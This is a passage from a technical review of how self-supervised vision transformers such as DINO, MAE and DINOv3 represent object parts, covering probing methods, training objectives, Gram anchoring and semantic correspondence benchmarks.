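The ranking of the networks also depends on the task. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report training one linear layer to locate people's joints in COCO. MAE came first with an average precision of 23.6, ahead of DINO with 16.6 and DeiT with 6.8. They suggest that this task needs simpler features than naming parts does, and that MAE has more of these because it learns to reproduce the colours of hidden patches. But *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that MAE does poorly when a probe must decide whether two patches belong to the same object.

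### Part information by layer

Zhu and colleagues used only the output of each encoder. *Teaching Matters* measured part information at every layer of six ViTs, using people's labels but no trained probe. Its researchers took the part outlines in PartImageNet, averaged the patch tokens that overlap each outline, and clustered the averages with k-means. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of items that carry the most common label in their cluster:

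$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_p |C_k \cap P_p|$$

Here $C_k$ is a cluster, $P_p$ is the set of items labelled as part *p*, and *N* is the number of items. People supply the outlines, so the test doesn't require the network to find the parts.

Purity generally rose with depth and peaked around layers 9 to 11 of 12. BEiT peaked earlier, probably because its last layers return to reconstructing the image. Zhu and colleagues' low scores for BEiT may therefore understate what its middle layers contain. A larger, 24-layer BEiT matched the best networks of any kind on parts, whereas larger versions of MAE did worse than the smaller one.

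In this test the fully supervised network had the purest part clusters. DINO and MoCo v3 were close behind and beat CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. This order contradicts the one in Zhu and colleagues' retrieval test, but the two studies used different supervised networks. The network in *Teaching Matters* had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection than the one DeiT learned from. Both studies found that supervised networks have a much clearer lead on whole objects than on parts.

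### Newer encoders

In *Sapiens2*, Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested DINO's successors and other encoders on images of people. They froze each encoder and trained the same kind of small decoder on it. The tasks included labelling body parts, with 29 classes, and locating points on the body. The encoders included the team's own Sapiens2 family of ViTs, which learned without labels from a billion images of people, and Perception Encoder, which learned from images with captions.

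| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | Body parts (mIoU) | Body points (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, H | 0.63 | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| DINOv2, G | 1.14 | 62.7 | 59.5 |
| DINOv3, B | 0.11 | 62.6 | 51.7 |
| DINOv3, 7B | 6.71 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Sapiens2, 5B | 5.07 | 69.6 | 74.7 |

The smallest DINOv3 in the comparison matches a DINOv2 ten times its size on body parts. A DINOv3 about sixty times larger than the smallest scores only five points higher on body parts, but more than sixteen points higher on body points. Perception Encoder's low scores may be partly due to the choice of layer, since its paper is subtitled "The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network".

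The decoder is more than a linear probe, so the scores reflect both the information in the encoder and what the decoder learned from thousands of labelled images. They measure differences between encoders better than they measure how much part information any one encoder holds. They are also not comparable with the LIP scores from 2023, which use different images and classes.

Linear probes of the newest networks do much better on whole objects and scenery than probes of older ones. On the full ADE20K benchmark with 150 classes, *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mIoU of 55.9 for its largest network and 49.5 for DINOv2, while Zhu and colleagues got 34.5 from the original DINO. Much of this gain probably comes from size, as the largest DINOv3 has billions of parameters and the DINO they tested has fewer than a hundred million. The gain may not extend to parts, because the 2023 results show that a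 network's rank on objects is a poor guide to its rank on parts.

### What the probe might be reading

As with any probe, high scores could come from the probe's own training, or from colour and position rather than parts.

The seven-way comparison suggests that the probe's training explains only some of the accuracy. The encoders shared an architecture and were tested with the same labels and probe, so their scores should be nearly equal if the probe's training explained everything. With a linear probe, accuracy on the birds ranges from 55.4% to 93.8%. The attentive probe narrows the range to 86.5% to 96.0% and raises BEiT's accuracy by 31 points, as one would expect if a more expressive probe can make up for poor features. The linear results therefore deserve more weight.

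Position is a more serious worry. It can't explain the results on crops, because every crop is centred on the annotated point. But it could help a probe classify parts in whole photographs, since heads are usually above legs.

In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a linear probe can recover a patch's coordinates from its features. They used 100 microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom, and trained the probe on about 2.5% of the patches. They scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

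| Encoder | Training | $R^2$ for position |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | labels | 0.07 |
| CLIP | captions | 0.12 |
| DeiT | labels | 0.21 |
| DINO (base size) | no labels | 0.71 |
| MAE | no labels | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 (small) | no labels | 0.86 |
| DINOv3 (small) | no labels | 0.97 |

So the objection applies most strongly to the self-supervised networks, including the DINO family, on which the claim about parts is based. DeiT, DINO and MAE come in the same order here as in the joint-location test, where position would clearly help. Three networks are too few to prove a connection, but some of DINO's small lead over DeiT could come from position in the segmentation test too.

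But Pawlowsky and colleagues also retrained DINOv2 to reproduce its own features with a positional encoding that uses only the distances between patches. The probe's $R^2$ for position fell from 0.86 to −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average. Yet linear probes on the new features labelled objects about as well as before on three benchmarks, and colour maps of the features still separated dogs' heads from their bodies. Object recognition evidently doesn't depend on absolute position. The same may be true of recognizing parts, but the evidence for that is only a few pictures.

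Zhu and colleagues noticed that the crops MAE retrieves often share similar hues. MAE's retrieval scores are close to random, so similar colour alone apparently doesn't sort the crops into parts. A trained probe could still use colour, for example by learning that the centre of an eye is usually dark.

### Control experiments

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one matters because a probe can do surprisingly well on random features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the second layer of ELMo, a language model, labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, although the ELMo probes were much more selective.

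Zhu and colleagues report no untrained baseline for parts. The "random" baseline in *Teaching Matters* replaces the features with Gaussian noise, which contains nothing about the image. This is easier to beat than an untrained ViT, whose features still carry some information about colour and position.

Zhu and colleagues did not run two simpler baselines that would address position and colour separately. One trains the probe only on each patch's row and column, and the other only on its raw colour values. DINO's mIoU of 28.9 on ADE20K-Part would look much less impressive if the coordinates alone gave 20 than if they gave 3.

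Random labels are harder to use well as a control. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels for linear probes that classify images, and accuracy on new images fell to between 0.02% and 0.20%, around the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) ran a similar test with attentive probes on video and also found scores close to chance. These results help to rule out errors such as test labels leaking into training. But any probe, however expressive, should fail on new images after training on shuffled labels, because those labels follow no rule that applies to new images. The results also don't rule out a reliance on colour, since shuffling breaks the link between colour and label too.

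Hewitt and Liang give every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe that memorizes words can succeed on new sentences. Image patches have no obvious counterpart to words, but they do have positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position in the text, so each position keeps its original mix of labels. This design could also work for image patches. Selectivity is again the difference between the scores on the real and the control labels.

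Suppose patch 2 shows an ear in 60% of a thousand dog portraits and background in the rest. A probe that uses only position always predicts "ear" there and scores 60% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 60% on the shuffled ones, 30 points of its accuracy come from something other than position. Researchers could also control for colour by shuffling labels among patches of similar colour. In the language models, selectivity was positive for all 50 main probes, so position alone does not explain their accuracy.

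*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in control tasks create an unnatural task that rewards pure memorization. The word "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but gets only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probe used an untrained model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. This dependence could mislead researchers who study image networks. If they gave each position a fixed random label, a probe on DINOv3 could probably learn the labels easily, because position is easy to read from its features. The resulting low selectivity would look like a lack of part information. Shuffling the real labels among patches at the same position avoids this, because position then doesn't help the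 probe predict which of those labels a patch received.

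## What the training method and the architecture each contribute

Zhu and colleagues compared seven networks with the same architecture and found that their part scores differ widely, so some of the difference must come from training. It isn't obvious how, because DINO's training objective contains no term for parts, or even for patches.

### The DINO objective

DINO uses two copies of the network during training, called the student and the teacher. It takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph and alters their colours. The student processes every crop, and the teacher processes only the large ones. In both copies, a projection head turns the final [CLS] vector into a set of outputs, 65,536 by default, that have no assigned meanings. The head is a small four-layer network that is removed after training.

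For a crop *x*, let $t_i(x)$ be the teacher's *i*-th output. The teacher's outputs become shares that add up to 1:

$$P_t(x)_i = \frac{\exp((t_i(x) - c_i)/\tau_t)}{\sum_k \exp((t_k(x) - c_k)/\tau_t)}$$

Here *c* is a running average of the teacher's outputs over many images, and the temperature $\tau_t$ controls how strongly the largest output dominates. The student's shares, $P_s$, follow the same formula with a temperature of their own and without *c*. (The text of Caron and colleagues' paper adds *c*, but the code subtracts it, as it should.) Training minimizes

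$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x \in G}\;\sum_{x' \in V,\; x' \neq x}\;\sum_i P_t(x)_i \log P_s(x')_i$$

where *G* contains the two large crops and *V* contains all the crops. With ten small crops, the loss compares 22 pairs.

Suppose there are only three outputs, and the teacher receives a large crop showing the whole dog from the earlier picture while the student receives a small crop showing an ear. The teacher's outputs are (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and *c* is (0.20, 0.20, 0.10). Subtracting *c* leaves (0.10, 0, 0), and a temperature of 0.05 gives the first output a share of 0.79, with the rest split evenly. If the student's outputs are (0.10, 0.20, 0.10), its temperature of 0.1 gives shares of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the loss for this pair is 1.44. If training changes the student's outputs to (0.20, 0.10, 0.10), the loss falls to 0.76. To make this change, the student needs some feature of the ear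 that predicts the teacher's outputs for the dog.

The loss changes only the student's weights. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ follow the student's weights $\theta_s$ slowly, by the rule

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with λ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1.

The two networks could match perfectly by responding identically to every image, which would be useless. Two steps prevent this. Subtracting *c*, known as centring, stops one output from dominating every time, but on its own it leads to all outputs having equal shares. The teacher's low temperature, known as sharpening, has the opposite effect. Caron and colleagues found that training collapses if either step is missing.

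Since the head receives only the [CLS] vector, the loss affects the last layer's patches only through the keys and values used to compute that vector. This may help explain why keys made better descriptors than tokens in Amir and colleagues' tests, although values did worst.

DINO's small crops hardly affect how well its attention maps outline whole objects. When Caron and colleagues trained DINO without them, the maps' Jaccard score only fell from 45.9 to 45.1, while a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 72.5%. MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, which also match views, had Jaccard scores between 46.3 and 47.8, slightly above DINO. The small crops might matter more for parts, because they make the network match an ear to a dog, but there is no such comparison for parts.

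### Predicting hidden patches

Masked image modelling works directly on patches, and its methods differ mainly in what the network predicts for the hidden patches. MAE predicts their colours, while BEiT predicts codes that a separate network computes from the image. CAE predicts both codes and the vectors its own encoder would compute for the hidden patches.

iBOT combines masking with DINO's loss. The student gets a large crop with some patches hidden, and the teacher gets the same crop complete. If *M* is the set of hidden patches, the extra loss for one crop is

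$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{r \in M}\sum_k q_{r,k}\log p_{r,k}$$

where $q_r$ and $p_r$ are the teacher's and the student's shares at patch *r*. This is the DINO loss with patches in place of crops, and it gives the patch tokens a training signal of their own.

What a network can learn from masking depends on which patches the program hides. The network can fill in half of the dog's ear well enough from the fur beside the gap, but when the whole ear is hidden, it does better with some representation of a head.

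*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* tested this idea on its synthetic boards. Some boards contained composite objects made of four smaller objects, each made of several tokens. When training hid only scattered tokens, the network could predict a missing token from the rest of the small object around it. Under this training, it developed no representation of the composite that a linear probe could separate, and it couldn't use the composite to restore a small object that was entirely hidden. To do either, it needed training that hid whole patches of tokens at once.

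*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) derives a more general result. If a hierarchy of hidden variables generates each image, with classes near the top and textures near the bottom, then masked training can recover some of those variables. Which level they come from depends on how patches are hidden. Parts would presumably lie somewhere in the middle. It is an open question whether real photographs follow such a hierarchy. The theorem also does not imply that part information will be prominent in the network, since MAE, the kind of network it describes, was close to random in retrieving bird parts.

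### From part to whole

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on parts that covers both kinds of training. Two random crops of a dog may show different parts of it, but the network has to produce matching outputs for them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the encoder (the ViT without its head) represents the part in the crop, and that the projection head infers the whole dog from it. They call this a part-to-whole task. They call masking a part-to-part task, because the network infers the hidden parts of an object from the visible ones. Either task would favour an encoder that represents parts well.

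If this is right, the head's output should be worse than the encoder's for retrieving parts and better for retrieving objects. Zhu and colleagues ran their retrieval tests on both outputs. The object tests used CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and objects cut out of COCO photographs. Each cell gives the average precision before and after the head.

| Encoder | Parts, CUB | Parts, COCO | Objects, CIFAR10 | Objects, COCO |
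|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 50.8 → 28.4 | 52.3 → 36.8 | 40.6 → 56.0 | 47.7 → 55.9 |
| DINO | 48.9 → 31.7 | 51.8 → 41.2 | 31.3 → 61.5 | 38.0 → 57.3 |
| iBOT | 49.3 → 31.2 | 59.2 → 41.5 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 53.2 → 55.8 |

All twelve changes go in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and most are large, but a simpler account also predicts them. The loss compares the heads' outputs, so training pushes the head to discard whatever differs between two crops of a photograph, including colour, blur and which part of the object is visible. The head keeps what the crops share, which is mostly the kind of object. This account doesn't require the head to infer a whole from a part.

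Zhu and colleagues also used MoCo v3 to search ImageNet for image squares similar to a chosen one. When they compared representations from before the projection head, the nearest squares showed the same part, but with representations from after it, they often showed other parts of the same object. A projection head that simply discarded information about the part would give the same result, so the published results fit the part-to-whole hypothesis but don't confirm it. To separate the two accounts, one would have to look for information that the projection head makes easier to read. For example, a probe could try to predict the shape of a bird's tail from a crop of the bird's head, first using the representation before the projection head and then the one after it. Only the part-to-whole account gives a reason to expect the second prediction to be better.

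Supervised training also involves a part-to-whole task. DeiT learned from random crops that carried the label of the whole photograph, so it had to learn to answer "dog" when shown an ear. The difference between DINO and DeiT may depend on which layers prepare the output for the loss. DINO has a four-layer head between its encoder and the loss, whereas a classifier usually has a single linear layer there, so DeiT's own last layers may have to do what DINO's head does. This would fit the finding of Amir and colleagues that a supervised ViT separates parts better two layers before the end. Some of DINO's advantage on parts may then exist only because researchers measure its features further from the loss.

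The part-to-part half of the hypothesis has weaker support, since only one of the three networks trained purely by masking, CAE, beat DeiT at part retrieval. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to CAE's explicit step for predicting the encoder's vectors for the hidden patches, which MAE and BEiT lack. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the prediction target matters at least as much as the masking.

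### Two architectures and two kinds of training

All of these networks are ViTs. To see what the architecture adds, *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* also tested a convolutional network, a ResNet, in two versions, one trained with DINO and the other on class labels. The task was to outline the objects that related photographs have in common, using the same forty sets as the comparison of keys with tokens. Amir and colleagues skipped the clustering and thresholded the networks' activations instead. The scores are Jaccard indices.

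| Training | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.0 | 37.7 |
| Class labels | 39.9 | 40.0 |

Training with DINO instead of class labels raises the ViT's score by 35 points and lowers the ResNet's by two. Switching from a ResNet to a ViT adds 37 points under DINO and nothing under class labels. Amir and colleagues conclude that the architecture and the training are both responsible, which seems right for this measure.

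However, the measure scores whole objects, and the researchers applied it differently to the two architectures. They thresholded attention heads in the ViTs and features in the ResNets, which have no attention heads. A ResNet also shrinks its feature maps until the deepest is 32 times smaller than the input, while a ViT keeps the same grid of patches throughout. A ResNet could therefore locate an object correctly and still outline it poorly. The supervised ViT's low score is also partly due to the choice of [CLS] attention, since its patch tokens followed objects through video nearly as well as DINO's.

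The architecture probably matters less for parts than this table suggests, because clustering a convolutional network's features separated bird parts only somewhat less well than clustering DINO's keys did.

### Segmentation from class labels alone

Yu, Chu and colleagues, in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, kept the class labels and changed the architecture. Their network, CRATE, looks much like a ViT, but every layer is an approximate step towards a stated goal:

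$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0\,\right]$$

*Z* stands for all the tokens of an image. *R* estimates how many bits it takes to record them to a fixed precision, so it is high when the tokens are varied. $R^c$ is the same kind of estimate, made after projecting the tokens onto a few low-dimensional subspaces *U*, and it is low when they are compact within each subspace. The last term counts the numbers in *Z* that aren't zero. The goal therefore favours tokens that are varied overall but compact within each subspace, and that contain many zeros.

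Each layer first takes a step that lowers $R^c$. The formula for this step is almost identical to self-attention, except that it uses one projection of each token as the query, key and value. The weight between two tokens depends on how similar they are in that projection, so the representations of similar patches move closer together. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton had proposed making the query, key and value equal in work on how networks could represent parts and wholes. A second step replaces the small network that a ViT applies to every token, and pushes many of the numbers in each token's representation towards zero.

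To see which change matters, they trained four versions of the small network on the same labelled images and scored each version's [CLS] attention maps against the outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012.

| Attention step | Second step | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE | CRATE | 23.9 |
| CRATE | ViT | 22.0 |
| ViT | CRATE | 18.4 |
| ViT | ViT | 14.1 |

A ViT of the same size trained with DINO scored 27.0. Changing only the attention step of the supervised ViT closes more than half of the gap between it and DINO. So a ViT trained on class labels does not inevitably lack object outlines.

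CRATE's advantage over the supervised ViT shrinks with size, though. In the next larger version, CRATE reached 23.6 and the supervised ViT 19.2, which narrows the gap from 9.8 points to 4.4. None of the networks did well on a harder task, finding the separate objects in COCO photographs. The larger CRATE had an average precision of 1.0 out of 100, compared with 0.4 for the supervised ViT and 1.8 for DINO.

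Yu and colleagues also report that parts emerge in CRATE, using a set of pictures as evidence. They ran photographs, including one of a horse, through the network, picked out four attention heads that seemed to have a meaning, and displayed the same heads on other animals. One highlights legs and another highlights ears and heads. Because the researchers chose the heads by eye and give no score for parts, the pictures show that such heads can exist in a network trained on class labels, but provide little evidence of how reliable they are.

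### The choice of photographs

DINO learned from ImageNet, where a typical photograph has one main object. Its training task, matching different views of the same image, depends on this to some extent. Two random crops of a dog portrait usually show the same dog, but two crops of a street might show a bicycle and a shop sign, and learning to match those would teach the network about streets rather than about either object.

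Masking has no such requirement, and a small experiment suggests that crowded photographs may even help. Zhu and colleagues tested a variant of MAE trained on COCO's everyday scenes. It scored 32.3 in retrieving bird parts, compared with 28.5 for the MAE trained on ImageNet, and 45.9 in labelling people's body parts in LIP, compared with 38.2. None of the seven main networks scored as high on LIP. However, the variant was designed for longer sequences of patches, so the comparison changes the method as well as the data. COCO also contains many people, which probably helps on LIP.

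DINOv3's developers started with about 17 billion images posted publicly on Instagram. They used DINOv2's features to group similar images, drew a balanced sample of 1.7 billion, and added images that resemble those in established datasets. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet images. *DINOv3* reports that in a shorter trial run, this mixture led to better results than the raw collection on all five tests. Accuracy in recognizing species, for example, rose from 70.1% to 87.0%. All five tests concern whole images, so they don't show whether the selection improves features for object parts.

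### Patch features in long training

DINOv3's first training phase sums DINO's loss, iBOT's loss and a small term that spreads out the features of different images. If these losses alone produced part-like features, more training should improve those features, or at least not make them worse.

In *DINOv3*, the network's accuracy in classifying images rose throughout training, but its accuracy in labelling the objects at each patch fell after about 200,000 steps. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, patch-labelling accuracy ended below its early level. *DINOv3* maps the cosine similarity between one patch and all the others. At 200,000 steps the similar patches form a clean region, but by 600,000 many irrelevant patches match as well. The patch tokens also became more similar to the [CLS] token, which means that they held less information specific to their own location.

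The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an early checkpoint of the same network as a guide. Let $X_S$ be a table with one row for each patch of an image, containing the current network's vectors scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ be the same table from the early checkpoint. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of $X_S X_S^{\top}$ is the cosine similarity of two patches. For the 16-patch dog picture, the loss compares two 16-by-16 tables and penalizes every pair of patches whose similarity has changed. It constrains only these similarities, so it would stay at zero if all the patch vectors rotated together.

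The developers switched this loss on after a million steps, and the patch features recovered within about 10,000 more. On ADE20K, mIoU rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early checkpoint processed the images at double resolution. Classification accuracy hardly changed. A checkpoint from a million steps worked poorly as the reference because the similarities between its patch features had already deteriorated.

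These results concern whole objects, but parts are likely to suffer too, because clustering relies on the same similarities between patches. The word "emergent" also needs a slight qualification. The structure was present in the early checkpoint without labels or a loss designed for it, but the largest models needed a deliberate correction to keep it.

The developers blame the image-level loss for gradually overwhelming the patch-level one. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, ran a cleaner comparison that casts some doubt on this. They trained ViTs of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without iBOT's patch loss and the masking it requires, keeping everything else the same. In one test, they cropped a tenth of an image, enlarged it, and checked whether each patch of the crop was most similar to a patch from the corresponding region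 of the full image.

| Size of ViT | Change in matching accuracy with iBOT's loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Small | −11.8 |
| Base | −16.9 |
| Large | +3.3 |
| Huge | +4.0 |

In the two smaller sizes, matching got worse late in training when the patch-level loss was on, while plain DINO generally held steady or improved, so the patch-level loss seems to have caused the decline at those sizes. In the base-size examples, plain DINO's similarity maps pick out the windows of a building, but with iBOT's loss the response spreads over the whole building, which suggests that the model distinguishes parts less clearly.

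The harm iBOT's loss did to matching seems to conflict with the labelled probes, where the original iBOT, also base-size, classified parts better than DINO. Both results can hold, because a probe can succeed where raw similarities fail, and the original networks differ in more than this one loss. In the controlled comparison, iBOT's loss improved object labelling at every network size, even where it harmed matching.

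Weng and colleagues tested how well a linear probe could recover colours, edges and textures from each patch token. iBOT's loss lowered all six of their scores at the last layer in the large and huge ViTs, but changed them little in the smaller ones. A big network trained with this loss thus matches places better even though a linear probe can recover less about how they look, which is some evidence that its patch vectors encode more than texture.

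In a retest, Gram anchoring raised the base-size ViT's matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, and to 40.8% when the guide was a checkpoint of plain DINO, nearly the level that DINO reaches without iBOT's loss. In the large ViT, neither guide improved matching consistently, though the plain DINO checkpoint restored some of the lost colour and texture information. Gram anchoring apparently preserves whatever similarities the guide has, so the result depends on whether the guide still has the right ones.

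## Matching parts across images and telling left from right

Semantic correspondence is the task of taking a point on one object, such as the tip of a dog's left ear, and finding the same point on another object, such as a cat. It requires more detailed features than clustering does, because a match must be on the correct ear, while a good "ear" cluster can include both.

The simplest method needs no training. If $F_s(q)$ is the network's vector at point *q* in the source image and $F_t(p)$ its vector at point *p* in the target image, the predicted match is the most similar point:

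$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \cos(F_s(q), F_t(p))$$

The usual score is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), where keypoints are points that people have marked in both images. A prediction counts as correct if it lies close enough to the marked point $p^+$:

$$\lVert \hat{p} - p^+ \rVert \le \alpha \cdot \max(h, w)$$

The fraction α is usually 0.1. Some studies take *h* and *w* from the whole image and others from a box drawn around the object, which can change the score. Suppose the target photograph is 500 pixels wide and 400 high, the dog's box is 200 by 150, and the predictions for four keypoints are off by 8, 15, 30 and 120 pixels. The limit is 20 pixels if *h* and *w* come from the box, giving a PCK of 50%, and 50 pixels if they come from the image, giving a PCK of 75%.

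### From DINO's keys to current scores

In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir and colleagues tested DINO on 360 image pairs from SPair-71k, a collection of about 71,000 pairs in 18 categories. They compared the last layer (layer 11, counting from zero) with layer 9. They also tried combining each patch's vector with information from the surrounding patches.

| Vector | Layer 9, context | Layer 9, no context | Layer 11, context | Layer 11, no context |
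|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 56.48 | 52.27 | 53.45 | 47.08 |
| Tokens | 56.03 | 50.14 | 50.34 | 46.09 |
| Queries | 54.96 | 49.35 | 52.35 | 42.64 |
| Values | 52.33 | 43.97 | 49.37 | 41.56 |

NBB, an earlier method that uses a convolutional network, scored 26.98. CATs, which learned from marked correspondences, scored 61.43.

Amir and colleagues explain the advantage of layer 9 with the example of a tail. A vector that records only the kind of part doesn't distinguish the base of the tail from the tip. Layer 9 still holds some information about position in the image, which helps as long as the two animals face the same way. Context also helps distinguish these points, and adding it reduces layer 9's lead over the last layer from 5.2 points to 3.0 when keys are used.

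DINO came within five points of the supervised method when matches were scored by the lenient rule based on image size. *Improving Semantic Correspondence with Viewpoint-Guided Spherical Maps* (Mariotti, Mac Aodha and Bilen, 2023) uses the size of the object's box instead and lists CATs at 49.9 and DINO at 32.6, a gap of 17.3 points. Its image pairs and settings also differ from those of Amir and colleagues, so the scoring rule may not explain all of the wider gap.

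The advice about layers and keys doesn't carry over well to DINO's successors. *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested DINOv2 layer by layer and got its best single-layer result, 43.1, from the tokens of the last layer. Combining the last five layers raised this to 48.5. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, clustered the vectors of ten networks. They argue that Amir and colleagues' findings about keys, and about position fading with depth, mainly hold for networks trained to match views. In networks whose training includes masking, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, the keys that cluster best still depend strongly on position.

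DINOv2 matches parts much better than the original DINO, and DINOv3 is slightly better than DINOv2. In *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, Wang (2026) measured a PCK of 57.0 for the large DINOv2 and 61.1 for the large DINOv3. *DINOv3* reports that its largest network scored 2.6 points higher than DINOv2 on a similar measure. In *SOCO*, Dünkel and Sunagad (2026) found that the two models scored about the same on the new object categories in their benchmark.

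Methods that learn from keypoint labels score far higher. *Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoAware-SC, which trains a small network on top of frozen features from DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv2 alone, with small trainable layers inserted into it and another that produces a finer grid of vectors. The table gives PCK with the box rule, averaged by image pair. The last column uses the same photographs but new keypoints, which the trained methods had not seen.

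| Method | Keypoint labels? | SPair-71k | New keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, nearest vector | no | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, nearest vector | no | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| GeoAware-SC | yes | 83.2 | 56.9 |
| MARCO | yes | 87.2 | 67.5 |

On the new keypoints, GeoAware-SC does slightly worse than the untrained features it builds on. MARCO does better because its training spreads the labels across the rest of the object's surface, using matches it finds itself. When Cuttano and colleagues removed that step, its score on the new keypoints fell to 41.8, well below that of plain DINOv2. A high score on SPair-71k therefore partly reflects what a method has learned about the labelled points, and the untrained scores better indicate what emerged without labels.

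### Swapped sides and repeated parts

Many of the errors are matches to the right kind of part but the wrong instance of it. Zhang and colleagues grouped the keypoints of each category into sets such as ears and paws. They then selected the cases where the target image shows more than one member of the set, so the method must choose between, say, a cat's four paws. These cases make up 59.6% of the keypoints in SPair-71k. DINOv2 scored 42.0 on them, compared with 53.9 overall.

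They also tested whether the features can be used to predict which way an animal is facing. They labelled 100 photographs of cats as left, right, front or back, and compared each with template pictures of cats in the four poses. For every patch on the cat, they measured the distance to the most similar patch in the template, then predicted the pose of the template with the smallest total distance. With DINOv2's features, this method distinguished front from back every time but left from right only 63.8% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. It distinguished left from right 95.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion's features.

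This measure is a demanding test for DINOv2 because it lets each patch match any patch in the template, regardless of position. It ignores that the head is to the left of the tail, so it can detect which way the cat faces only if individual vectors differ between a cat facing left and one facing right.

Mariotti and colleagues found the same confusion in cars, where DINOv2's features are similar on the left and right sides and on all the wheels. They point out that PCK misses many of these errors because it only scores points visible in both images. If the source shows a car's front left wheel and the target shows only the right side of another car, PCK skips that wheel, so it doesn't penalize a network that confidently matches it to a right wheel.

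Their alternative, keypoint average precision (KAP), includes every keypoint visible in the source image. If the keypoint is also visible in the target image, the highest similarity near it is a positive example and the highest similarity elsewhere is a negative one. If it isn't visible, the highest similarity anywhere in the target is a negative example. A method scores well if its positive examples have higher similarities than its negative ones.

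DINOv2's average was 56.2 in PCK and 46.5 in KAP. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the change from PCK to KAP varied by category. The score fell from 52.3 to 36.3 for buses and from 51.5 to 31.7 for cars, which have matching sides and repeated wheels. It rose for bottles, chairs, potted plants and televisions, although the paper's text says that scores fell in every category.

Wang isolated the choice between left and right. Each test compares the vector at a part in the source image, such as a left eye, with the vectors at both eyes in the target image. The network is correct if the target's left eye is more similar. Since both locations are given, the network can't fail by matching the part to the background, and guessing scores 50%.

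Wang then separated the cases by position. If the left eye is on the left of the object's box in the source image and on the right in the target image, matching by position would tend to pick the wrong eye.

| Features | All cases | Position favours the wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 58.6 | 33.6 |
| DINOv3 | 64.9 | 36.1 |
| CLIP | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 49.9 |
| GeoAware-SC | 90.6 | 81.6 |
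| MARCO | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| Box side alone | 67.1 | 0.0 |

The last row shows a rule that ignores the features and picks the part on the same side of the box. It beats both DINOv2 and DINOv3. When the part in the matching position is the wrong one, both models do worse than guessing, so their vectors must contain some information about position that substitutes for which side of the animal the part is on.

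Suppose the first number in each vector represents "eye" and the second represents the side of the picture, with negative meaning left. The left eye in the source image has the vector (5, −1). In the target image the animal has turned, so its left eye is on the right side of the picture and has the vector (5, 1), while its right eye has the vector (5, −1). The source eye's cosine similarity is 0.92 with the correct eye and 1 with the wrong one, so choosing the most similar vector matches it to the wrong eye.

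To examine this part of the vector alone, Wang ran every image through the network twice, once as it was and once mirrored. If *F* is the vector at a point on the object and $\tilde{F}$ the vector at the same point in the mirrored image, then

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}(F - \tilde{F})$$

keeps only what mirroring changes. In the example, the source eye gives (0, −1), and "eye" drops out. With DINOv2's *O*, accuracy over all cases rose to 70.7%, but it fell to 17.7% when the side of the box favoured the wrong part. When four other simple position rules agreed with the box, it was 3.0%.

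DINOv2 also seems to hold some information about an object's own left and right, though position usually outweighs it when the two disagree. When the box rule gave no preference, *O* was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best position rule.

### What repairs the errors

Zhang and colleagues first tried a fix that required no training. They flipped or rotated the source image, kept the version whose features best matched the target's, and then matched the points. For the combined features of DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, this raised PCK from 49.3 to 56.8 in cases with several similar parts.

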